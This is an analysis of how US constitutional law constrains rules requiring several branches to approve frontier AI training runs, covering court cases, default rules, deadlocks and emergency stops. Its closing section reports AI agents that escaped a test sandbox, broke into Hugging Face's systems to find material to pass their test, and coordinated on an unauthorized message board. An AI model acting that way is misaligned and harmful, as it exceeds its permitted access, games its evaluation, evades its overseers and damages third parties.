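British judges have their role in the double lock because Parliament gave it to them by statute. The US Congress has less freedom to assign such roles, because the Constitution sets out how each branch must act and judges strike down laws that depart from it. No American court has tested a rule requiring several branches to agree before a training run. The closest cases concern a deportation, a round of budget cuts and a dismissal, so applying them to AI requires inference.

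### A vote by a committee or a single house

A committee of Congress seems the natural body to give the legislature's approval. Its members could study the subject, hear evidence in private and vote within days. Congress often used to reserve such powers, called legislative vetoes, which let one or both houses, or a committee, cancel an executive act without passing a law. The Supreme Court's opinion in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) cites a count of 295 such provisions added to 196 statutes since 1932.

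Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student, had overstayed his visa. In 1974 an immigration judge, acting under the attorney general's authority, let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to overrule such a decision by resolution. In December 1975 a subcommittee chairman asked the House to overrule the decisions in six of 340 cases, including Chadha's. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, and they passed it without debate or a recorded vote. The immigration judge then ordered Chadha deported.

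In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the House could not, on its own, overturn the attorney general's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. Under Article I of the Constitution, a bill needs a majority in both houses (bicameral passage) and must then go to the president to sign or veto (presentment). Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. James Madison worried that Congress would get around the president by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", so the drafters extended the requirement to those as well. The justices held that the House's action had to meet these requirements because it changed the legal position of someone outside Congress, since Chadha would have stayed in the country without it.

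A committee's vote on a training run would change a developer's legal position in the same way if the run were lawful only with the vote. The reasoning also applies to a vote by one house, or by both houses if it bypasses the president. It rules out the legislative signature suggested earlier, which would have needed the consent of both the majority and the minority. The Constitution lets one house act alone in four matters outside its own affairs: the House can impeach, and the Senate can try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties.

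Justice Byron White argued in dissent that a house that did not object had in effect approved, so both houses and the executive had agreed. The majority replied that Congress cannot enact the executive's proposals by staying silent. A law requiring several branches to agree therefore could not count a committee's failure to object as Congress's agreement.

Congress can still require reports and put an expiry date on an agency's authority. A statute could require the agency to send every approval to a committee and wait 30 days before the permit took effect. The committee could use that time to hold hearings, embarrass the agency or threaten its budget, but the agency would still make the final decision.

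### An auditor who answers to Congress

Congress already has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, and the Senate confirms the choice. Only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites a cause such as inefficiency or neglect of duty.

Under a 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit, the president's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the deficit and the cuts needed to meet a target. The comptroller general reviewed their figures and reported to the president, who had to order the cuts in the report. The Supreme Court held the comptroller general's role unconstitutional in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because Congress cannot carry out the laws itself and so cannot give that job to an officer it can dismiss.

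The law called the comptroller general's decision a report, but the president had to obey it, so the justices treated it as an exercise of executive power. A GAO finding that automatically stopped a training run would have the same defect. GAO could still inspect data centers, test models and publish what it found, because none of that binds anyone. Weeks after the ruling, GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) urged careful thought before anyone changed the office's relationship with Congress and the president.

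### An agency head the president cannot dismiss

For ninety years, Congress had another way to create a body that could withhold approval independently of the president. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for specified causes. An AI commission of this kind would have been an obvious choice.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He cited none of the statute's causes for removal and told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

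Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that officers who use that power act for the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. His historical evidence is directly relevant to rules that require several bodies to agree. When the framers met in 1787, most state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers rejected that model for the presidency. Alexander Hamilton objected that a divided executive hides mistakes and makes it hard to know whom to blame. The same could happen if three bodies approved a training run that ended badly, although publishing each body's vote and reasons would help.

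The decision covers agencies that carry out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house or suing in federal court. An office that grants and refuses training permits would almost certainly be covered. The president could then dismiss its head, or every member of its board, for refusing to approve a training run.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for the dissenters that the history was much less clear than the majority claimed and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for over a century. The majority answered that an agency free of the president tends to become more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. Both sides have a point about an AI commission, because its members would still need money from Congress but could at least have refused a president without losing their jobs.

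The justices did not settle whether judges of specialized courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the constitutional protections of ordinary federal judges, can keep their protection from dismissal. They also distinguished the Federal Reserve because it resembles the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices voted 5–4 to keep in place an order protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while she contests her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reads it more broadly, as upholding the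 governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's history. An AI regulator would have no comparable history.

An earlier suggestion, letting a court choose the auditor, is now in doubt too. The Constitution allows Congress to have courts appoint "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. But the Congressional Research Service says the ruling raises the question of whether the president could dismiss such an officer directly.

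Under the rulings of 1986 and 2026, an auditor's binding vote is unconstitutional if Congress can dismiss the auditor, and protecting the auditor from dismissal without cause is probably unconstitutional too. The remaining option is to let the president dismiss the auditor at will, which would give the president control of both the auditor's vote and the agency's.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might still limit the president through procedural rules, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the other party to agree. The president could dismiss both of the other party's members, but the board could not then authorize any training run until the Senate confirmed replacements.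 The rule would therefore make it harder for a president to push a run through, but would not stop a president from blocking one.

### What a judge could be asked

The president cannot dismiss ordinary federal judges, who serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, so a court is the only keyholder on the list that is clearly independent. But Congress cannot simply give judges a vote on AI policy, because Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies", meaning real legal disputes between parties. The Supreme Court said in 1983, quoting an earlier decision, that judges do not sit "as a committee of review".

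Ordinary court review protects much better against abusive refusals than against abusive approvals, because judges usually review an executive decision after someone sues over it. A developer whose application the agency refused could sue, and a judge could order the agency to reconsider if it had ignored the statute. In the Chadha opinion, the justices observed that nobody has both a reason and a right to appeal when the attorney general lets a person stay in the country, and they knew of no court that had reviewed such a decision. Similarly, a developer that has received its permit will not sue, and a member of the public who fears the model might struggle to prove a personal injury before the model exists.

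Judges approve some executive acts in advance. To get a search warrant, a police officer swears to certain facts, and a judge decides, without hearing from the suspect, whether they give probable cause to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, reviews requests for many national security wiretaps in a similar way. Its judges meet in secret and generally must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

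These orders fit the judicial role because a judge applies a legal standard to facts about a particular target, and the order lets the government intrude on someone's privacy. The target may also be able to challenge the evidence later. A judge reviewing a training permit would also apply a legal standard to particular facts, but the permit allows a willing company to proceed and intrudes on nobody's rights, so the Supreme Court might not accept that an application for one is a case. A statute could make permits more like warrants by requiring the agency to ask a judge to confirm each one and by appointing a lawyer to argue against it. The surveillance court can already appoint outside lawyers to advise it on difficult questions.

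Whatever its form, the statute would have to give the judge a question that evidence can answer. A judge could decide whether the developer's previous model scored below the danger thresholds set in the law, whether the data center has the required security, and whether the chips assigned to the run could exceed the permitted number of operations. The Constitution probably bars federal judges, even with expert advice, from deciding whether a new model's benefits are worth the risk, because that is a policy choice.

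A lawsuit to stop a training run, as in ARI's blueprint, is more likely to be constitutional because it is the kind of dispute between two parties that federal courts routinely hear.

### A ban that only a new law can lift

Congress can take part in individual decisions by legislating. A statute would forbid training above a compute threshold, and each permission would be a new law passed by both houses and presented to the president. This satisfies the Chadha decision because every permission follows the procedure in Article I.

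O'Keefe proposes a default ban on the government's own use of AI in sensitive areas such as criminal investigation. He models it partly on the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from enforcing domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorizes it. A president could claim the same constitutional exception for a military training run. O'Keefe would punish federal employees who willfully broke the ban and vendors who willfully helped them. He compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has provided.

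He argues that Congress should vote on each system because builders make too many design choices to regulate them all in advance. Judging a particular system from its test results is easier than writing rules for every possible one. He compares the process to a Senate confirmation hearing, where senators consider a nominee's past conduct and character. That argument is much weaker for votes before training, because Congress would be judging a plan instead of a system.

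O'Keefe would have Congress give advance approval to AI that seems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as systems built for a single narrow task, and to testing and development. He would also give agencies a generous budget for prototypes, so that vendors would take part even though Congress might reject the result. A concurrence rule for training would remove the advance approval for development by requiring a vote before it began. Developers would need some other way to learn what Congress would accept, such as early hearings on their plans.

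Approving categories in advance is still useful. A training statute could permit every run below the threshold, and perhaps larger runs that repeat an approved design with more data. Each permission could list the changes it allows. O'Keefe would let agencies fix faults and improve security without returning to Congress, but would forbid them to adapt a system to riskier uses. The equivalent for a trained model would be a limit on the compute used for fine-tuning. O'Keefe also suggests expiry dates and a provision that voids the approval if the agency breaks any condition.

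The proposed Congressional AI Research Office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, along with shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. The office would also have people with security clearances and secure computers on which members could try out prototypes. It could run its own tests, but it would rely heavily on tests by others and check whether they were sound. This would provide an independent auditor without conflicting with the 1986 ruling, because the office would advise legislators and leave the binding decision to a law.

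O'Keefe also replies to the objection about gridlock that Congress has made decisions this detailed before. Early Congresses fixed the number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress today is closely involved in major weapons purchases. He admits that a research office alone is unlikely to revive Congress. Gridlock would do less harm to the government's own use of AI than to private training, because human investigators can continue the work if Congress fails to approve an AI investigator, while a company has no substitute for a training run that Congress fails to approve.

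Congress has also tried deciding individual cases by law and given up. Before it let the attorney general suspend deportations, it passed private bills for particular people, a procedure the Supreme Court called "clumsy" and time-consuming. Frontier training runs would be far fewer than deportation cases, so the workload might be bearable. But Justice Lewis Powell raised a second problem in Chadha's case. He agreed with the result for a different reason, which was that he thought the House had acted as a court by deciding whether particular people met a legal standard, without the safeguards of a trial. Members voting on one company's application could face the same criticism, especially if they refused it because they believed the company had broken the law.

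### The Gillibrand bill and a weaker alternative

The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced in 2026, would apply this structure to weapons. The defense secretary would need a joint resolution of approval before the military used or fielded fully autonomous weapons. For other "high-consequence" uses, including nuclear command and cyber operations, senior officials would only have to approve the use and notify Congress, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) counts the act among six Senate bills on military AI that their sponsors wrote with the annual defense bill in mind. Gillibrand planned to offer parts of hers as an amendment to the defense bill.

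A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, relies on the executive instead. It restricts autonomous weapons but lets the defense secretary waive the limits in extraordinary circumstances. John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that a vote of Congress is better than a waiver when the stakes are this high. A defense secretary who wants a weapon can sign a waiver in an afternoon, while a joint resolution needs public support from majorities in both houses.

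Gillibrand's bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems and systems for defensive purposes. The Defense Department would presumably be the first to decide whether a weapon was exempt, much as the German government decided for itself that its flights over Turkey needed no vote.

The veto also matters less in Gillibrand's bill than it would for private training. The defense secretary asks for permission on behalf of the administration, so the president will normally want to sign the resolution. If a private developer needed permission, a president who favors its rival might veto the resolution after both houses had passed it.

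Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a weaker check that needs no vote, modeled on the law on covert action (secret operations abroad in which the government hides its role). Before an agency used high-risk AI for national security, the president would sign a determination that the use was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The president would then have to notify certain committees within a short time and keep them informed of failures and major changes.

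Congress could constitutionally require the president to sign a formal determination before a frontier model is trained and report it to congressional committees, since reporting duties are lawful. The president would then be on record as having made the decision, and government lawyers would probably review the determination because it had to be formally drafted. But the committees could only object, so a president willing to sign could still authorize training alone.

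### Who could block a run

The table compares four lawful or probably lawful designs. It assumes that the president controls the agency, as the 2026 ruling implies, and that Congress passes no further law unless the design calls for one.

| Design | Who can authorize a run | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, with a new law for each run | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Either house, or the president unless two-thirds of both houses override |
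| Agency permit that Congress can cancel by joint resolution | The president, unless two-thirds of both houses object | The president |
| Agency permit that a court can order if the developer meets the legal conditions | The president, or a court if the agency refuses | Nobody, if the conditions are met |
| No permit, but the government can ask a court to stop a run | The developer | Nobody |

A default ban makes a training run illegal unless Congress approves it. This gives the strongest protection against a president who wants to train a dangerous model, at least while different parties control the branches. It also lets either house block a rival's run without holding a vote or giving a reason. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can usually block a run too. That gives the minority party something like the approval power that a congressional committee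 cannot lawfully hold, but the majority could change the Senate's rules to remove it.

Each design in the table guards well against one abuse but poorly against the other. The 2-of-3 and 3-of-4 rules were meant to guard against both. They are hard to reproduce under the US Constitution because Congress cannot be one of several equal approvers. It can only pass laws, and a law can authorize a training run regardless of what the agency, the auditor or the court thinks. A later Congress could also exempt a favored company in a few lines of an unrelated bill. O'Keefe acknowledges that today's Congress cannot bind its successors.

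Adding a court does not solve this problem either. If the statute required a judge to confirm every permit and also let a judge order a permit when the agency refused, the judge would decide every application and the agency's vote would have no effect. With only one keyholder securely independent of the president, power would no longer be shared.

It may be better to treat the government's runs and private runs differently. When the government trains a model for its own use, the main danger is that a president authorizes something abusive, and a refusal by Congress doesn't harm anyone's rival. A default ban, with a new law required for each run, fits that case. The ban should also cover private runs that the government orders or pays for, because otherwise the president could ask a company to do the training. For other private runs, abusive refusal is a serious danger, so the agency should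 have to grant the permit when the developer meets conditions written in the statute, and a court should be able to enforce this. The president could still wrongly approve a private run as a favor. Requiring a judge to confirm approvals above a second, higher threshold would reduce that risk, if the Supreme Court allowed judges to play this role.

The drafters would also have to plan for a court striking down part of the statute. When the Supreme Court struck down the House's veto over deportations, it left the attorney general's power in place, partly because the immigration statute provided that the rest should remain in force if any part was held invalid. In the FTC case, the Court noted that it had likewise removed earlier dismissal protections while keeping the agencies. A concurrence statute could lose its checks one by one until a single agency under the president held the entire permit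 power. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in the FTC case that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take such power back.

Congress can prevent the agency from issuing permits without another keyholder's vote by stating that its permit power ends if a court removes that vote. It can also write a substitute procedure into the law, as it did in the 1985 deficit law. The Supreme Court allowed that procedure to take effect. The two budget offices would send their report to a joint committee, which would have five days to turn it into a joint resolution. Both houses would then vote on the resolution without amendments. A training law could use the same procedure for any run awaiting the lost vote.

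### Parliamentary systems

The Supreme Court contrasted the American system with Britain's, where ministers sit in Parliament. Parliamentary systems can often give one house or a committee a binding vote by ordinary statute. In Germany, the Bundestag alone votes on whether to approve the executive's armed deployments. The Chadha ruling would forbid such a one-house vote in the United States. But a parliamentary cabinet normally commands a majority in the house that votes, so independent approval would have to come from judges, a second chamber that the government does not control, or a committee where the opposition has a veto. In Britain, a governing majority could repeal even that requirement by passing another act. The Bundestag's vote is more secure because the Constitutional Court derived it from the constitution, so an ordinary majority cannot abolish it.

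## What happens if the branches cannot agree?

When a developer asks for permission to train a frontier model, a keyholder can vote no, the keyholders can split too evenly for either side to win, or a keyholder can fail to answer. It may not answer because it is waiting for a better offer, has too few staff to read the file, or has no members. The default rule determines what happens to a training run when the keyholders reach no decision, and therefore who gains from the delay.

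### Refusal, disagreement and silence

With three keyholders and a threshold of two, a full vote always produces a decision, because at least two will vote the same way. Four keyholders can split evenly. A 2–2 vote blocks the run if the law requires three approvals, but allows it if the law requires three objections to stop a run.

A keyholder who fails to answer causes trouble however many keyholders there are. Suppose two of three must approve and one does not answer. If the law counts silence as refusal, the other two must both approve, so each has a veto. If it counts silence as approval, either of them can authorize the run alone. The table uses the invented error rates from earlier.

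| 2-of-3 rule | Probability of approving a dangerous run | Probability of refusing a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| All three vote | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| One is silent, and silence forbids | 0.040 | 0.190 |
| One is silent, and silence permits | 0.360 | 0.010 |

If a missing decision counts as a refusal, a body whose approval is required can stop a training run by doing nothing, and it never has to defend its choice. This may benefit a competing developer or an official with a grudge against the applicant. Under a default ban that only a new law can lift, Congress blocks a run by not voting. If a missing decision counts as approval, a developer can get its run approved by waiting, and a president who wants the run can help by cutting the reviewer's staff or leaving its seats empty.

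The choice also matters for the five-member board with a four-vote rule described in the last section. A president who dismissed the other party's two members would leave it one vote short of a decision. Every training run would then be blocked if the board's silence counts as refusal, and allowed if it counts as approval.

A statute could also vary the default with the risk, as the US law on nuclear exports does.

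### A deadline that favors the developer

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposed federal framework published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the default would be to allow release, and developers "should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

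Two weeks later, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organization, criticized this clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She points out that the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also accepts that there is a legitimate case against putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

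CAISI may well be overloaded. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts its budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Khan doubts that even $100 million would solve the problem, because CAISI must compete with AI companies for scarce experts. OpenAI says evaluations should become mandatory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but a later administration could shrink the office after the law took effect.

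CAISI has no veto under OpenAI's plan, so a missed deadline would only deprive the public of a report. The same clause in a concurrence rule would do more damage, because it would count a missing vote as approval. Developers would have a reason to submit several large applications at once to delay reviewers, and the executive could authorize runs by cutting the reviewers' budget.

### Veto players and vetocracy

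George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier. How much harder depends on how far apart their positions are and on what happens if they fail to agree.

Suppose the conditions on a training run range from 0 (none) to 10 (effectively a ban). The agency wants 3, the legislature wants 6, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own position. If failure to agree means a ban, the agency would accept anything below 10 and the legislature anything between 2 and 10, so they could settle anywhere between 2 and 10. If failure to agree instead leaves light conditions in place at 4, the agency would accept only lighter conditions and the legislature only stricter ones, so nothing changes.

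The same two bodies would therefore reach a deal under one default and deadlock under the other. Adding a court that wanted 5 would make no difference in either case because its position lies between theirs, which Tsebelis calls absorption. But if the default were a ban, a third body that wanted 9 would accept only conditions between 8 and 10. Whoever drafts the proposal also has an advantage. If the default were a ban, the agency could offer 3 and the legislature would accept it.

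There is a case for letting keyholders attach conditions to their approval. The German parliament can approve or reject a request to deploy soldiers but cannot amend it. A similar rule for training would force keyholders who disagreed about the details to vote on the whole run. Some keyholders may also want training to stay banned. A keyholder working for a competitor, for example, would be happy to see the talks fail.

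Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, uses the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many groups can block decisions that government stops working. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he applied it to the United States, where polarized parties and well-organized lobbies exploit the many points at which the Constitution lets someone block a decision. An AI permit that required four separate approvals would add several more of these points.

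One defense of stalemate is that it can be the purpose of a check. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in 1788 by arguing that preventing bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1926 that the framers separated powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". This argument is persuasive when a government wants to train a model for its own use, because a stalemate only keeps the government from gaining a new power. It is much less persuasive when a company wants to train one, because an unexplained refusal to let one company compete can itself be an arbitrary use of power.

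### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, is an example of both disagreement and silence. Congress created it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most important decisions need four votes, so a 3–3 party split can block them even when every seat is filled. Caroline Hunter, a former Republican commissioner, attributed the frequent stalemates to the commission's bipartisan structure, according to The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*. Other former commissioners, including a Republican, blamed some Republican members' lack of interest in applying the law.

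When fewer than four members are in office, the FEC cannot decide at all. Garrett (2025) counts four such periods in *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service report. The first three lasted six months in 2008, about nine months in 2019 and 2020, and about six months in the second half of 2020. The fourth began on 30 April 2025. One Republican had resigned in January to work for the vice president, President Trump had removed a Democrat, and a second Republican left when his term ended. A third Republican resigned in October 2025, leaving two Democrats.

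As of 2 December 2026, the Federal Election Commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, its longest such period in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The president nominated two Republicans in February 2026, and confirming them would restore the quorum, but the Senate had not held a hearing on either by October. Democratic senators objected that he had ignored the candidate their leader had submitted, according to the Office of Senator Padilla's *Letter to President Trump re FEC Nominations* (2026).

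The FEC closed 180 enforcement cases in the 12 months before it lost its quorum and has closed none since, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). Its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in a year. In 95 cases, the five-year period for seeking civil penalties in court will soon expire, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*. This inaction benefits those accused of breaking the law, including the president, who nominates the commissioners. He is accused of controlling a political fund that federal law bars officeholders from controlling. The fund denies any impropriety.

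A candidate who follows an FEC advisory opinion can use it as a defense later, but the commission needs four votes to issue one. Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked in April 2026 whether she could spend campaign money on childcare while she voted in Congress, and an official told her that the commission could not answer. The vacancies that kept the commission from answering her also let people accused of violations avoid penalties. An AI regulator without a quorum would likewise be unable to issue permits or fines if both required its vote.

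### One senator and several hundred officers

A branch, or even one of its members, can also withhold consent to get something unrelated. The US Senate must confirm the promotions of senior military officers, and it usually approves them in large groups by unanimous consent. A single objection forces a separate vote on each officer. From early 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, objected to all of these promotions because of a policy the officers had no say over. The Pentagon had begun paying travel costs for service members who had to leave their state for an abortion.

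By December more than 400 promotions were waiting. The Senate had voted separately on a few of the most senior, including the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fellow Republicans criticized the tactic, and a Senate committee backed a temporary change in procedure to get around it. Tuberville gave way on 5 December, and the Senate confirmed about 425 officers that day. He dropped his last objections two weeks later, although the Pentagon had not changed its policy.

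Tuberville argued that the Pentagon had bypassed Congress and that the Senate was free to vote on the officers one by one. He had a point about the voting, but the Senate did not have time to vote on every officer individually, which allowed one senator out of a hundred to hold up the promotions. If a legislature had to approve a training run, one of its members could hold up the run in the same way over an unrelated dispute, such as a factory closure or a judge's appointment. The developer would be an even better target than the officers because it might be paying for thousands of idle chips during the delay.

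### What a delay costs

How much a blocker gains from a delay depends on how long a lead in model capability lasts. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of model capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

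A developer with a typical lead could lose it if one branch did not respond for seven weeks. If every developer waited equally long, their order would not change, so the abuse to watch for is making some wait longer than others. Publishing the waiting time for each application would expose it.

Waiting also affects competition with other countries. Epoch AI found in May that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model in October. Opponents of a domestic permit can argue that a four-month stalemate in Washington would let Chinese developers, who would not wait for an American court, catch up.

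The argument is strong against a stalemate with no end, but its strength against a fixed wait depends on when the wait takes place. If developers can apply while they are still planning a run, an eight-week review need not delay anything. If they can apply only after finishing their previous model, and they train two a year, they lose 16 weeks a year, which is almost the whole four-month gap. However, keyholders who review an application during planning would be judging a less complete plan.

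The four-month figure is also a rough guide to the gap between countries. Some open models are American, and some foreign developers may have better models that they have not released. Followers learn partly from the leaders' published models, so slowing the leaders might slow the followers too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Deadlines and tie-breakers

A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when a keyholder misses it. Khan's extension avoids automatic permission, but a keyholder that could extend repeatedly could block training indefinitely. One reasonable rule would give a keyholder 30 days, plus a single 30-day extension if it publishes an explanation. That is longer than the median lead, so the developer should be able to file while still planning the training run.

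If a branch has not answered after 60 days, its silence should count as refusal if the government wants the model for itself. If a private developer wants to train the model, it should be able to ask a judge to order a decision. US courts can already order a federal agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, although they generally cannot tell it what to decide. They could not order Congress to act, and a board with no members could not carry out an order.

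Giving one keyholder a casting vote would end ties among four. If the court's vote decided every 2–2 split, then with the invented error rates, the probability of approving a dangerous run would rise from 0.027 to 0.104, while the probability of refusing a safe one would fall from 0.052 to 0.028. These are the same figures as for a 2-of-3 rule, so the casting vote would remove the extra safety that the fourth keyholder provided. It would also make the court a more valuable target, because anyone who controlled it and one other keyholder could authorize or block any run. It would be simpler to treat a 2–2 vote as a refusal and let the developer return with a changed plan.

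### Substitute keyholders

A statute could name a substitute who votes when a keyholder's seat is empty or the keyholder misses the deadline. Lowering the number of votes required instead would be a mistake. If a 2-of-3 rule became 1-of-2 whenever a seat was vacant, a president could dismiss one keyholder and let a single loyal one authorize training runs.

FEC commissioners can stay in office after their terms expire until someone replaces them, and one of the two remaining members has done so since 2023. This keeps seats filled when the Senate is slow to confirm successors, but not when commissioners resign or are dismissed. Over the past 25 years, the Senate has taken a median of 91 days to confirm an FEC nominee, according to the news site NOTUS.

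In the United States, the larger risk is now that the president will dismiss the members who have to agree. The Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections, needs three of its four members to agree before it can act. On 9 July 2026, ten days after the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of an FTC commissioner, the president dismissed the election commission's two Democratic appointees, according to USA Today's *Trump fires members of key election commission ahead of midterms*. The two Republican appointees had already resigned, so the commission had no members left.

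Filling empty seats can also be a form of capture. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, needs three members for major decisions and has depended on one Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, to reach that number. In December 2026 the Senate was considering a nominee who would become the third Republican member, giving the party a quorum without her. The Los Angeles Times' *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that Democrats expect the president to dismiss Kotagal once the nominee is confirmed.

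The substitute has to be someone the president doesn't control, and the statute has to identify that person before any dispute begins. In many countries, a retired judge whom a court picks by lot would meet both conditions. In the United States, the president could probably dismiss the substitute too, so requiring four votes on a five-member board may be the best protection available.

### Permission in stages and stated reasons

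Branches that cannot agree on a whole training run might agree on the first tenth of it, then vote again after testing the partly trained model, as renewable chip licenses would allow. If they reached no decision at that point, the developer could finish the work already approved but could not start the next part. Sexton similarly suggests that any decision to block a model's release should have a time limit and be reversible where possible.

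The drawback is that a keyholder who wants a favor gains bargaining power as the run proceeds, because a developer that has spent $250 million on a half-finished model has more to lose from a refusal than one that has spent nothing. Later votes should therefore be limited to what the tests have revealed since the previous vote, so that keyholders cannot reopen settled questions.

That limit works only if keyholders must give reasons. A refusal would then count only if it named a condition in the statute and the evidence that the developer had failed to meet it. An objection like Tuberville's would be invalid on its face. A court could check whether the evidence supported the reason, and other developers could learn what to change in their own plans.

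The government does not currently always give reasons for its decisions. In June 2026 it used export controls to force a worldwide suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards. According to Sexton, it later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe. He notes that the government treated an OpenAI model with similar capabilities very differently, and that the public cannot tell whether politics played a part.

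Officials whose approval is required can disguise their motives for objecting. A legislator who wants a factory for his district can cite concerns about the data center's security, and a judge may find enough evidence to let the objection stand. In the United States, a court could not make members of Congress justify their votes on a bill. A rule requiring relevant reasons would still catch careless or openly unrelated objections, and it would make pretexts harder to invent.

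## Can an emergency exception be kept narrow?

An emergency exception lets fewer keyholders act than the concurrence rule normally requires, for a limited time. It could let a single keyholder stop a training run that looks dangerous, or start a run because there seems to be no time to ask the others. A statute should treat the two cases separately, because a mistaken stop is much easier to correct than a mistaken start.

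### Stopping a run and starting one

If a keyholder stops a run by mistake, the developer loses time, but it can resume training from the latest saved copy of the model. At the early-2024 price used earlier, 50,000 idle chips cost about $6.7 million a day, or $47 million a week, which is less than a tenth of the cost of the whole run. A stop of several weeks does more damage because a typical lead in model capability lasts only about seven weeks.

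A mistaken decision to start training under an emergency exception is hard to undo. The model still exists after the exception lapses, and anyone who holds the weights can copy them. A court could order the developer to delete every copy, but nobody can prove that no copy is left.

Governments also have less need to start a run quickly. A run that takes eleven weeks would produce its model after most emergencies were over, so a government in a hurry would do better to use or fine-tune an existing model. In a long war it might need a new model, but the keyholders would have time to vote. A leader might also declare an emergency to escape the other branches' control, as South Korea's president tried to do in December 2024.

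### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest recent case for a fast stop is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board that week.

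Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate what its agents were doing, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, it found that they were probably responsible.

OpenAI itself ordered the pauses that followed. It halted the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. The company mentions no order from a court or a government.

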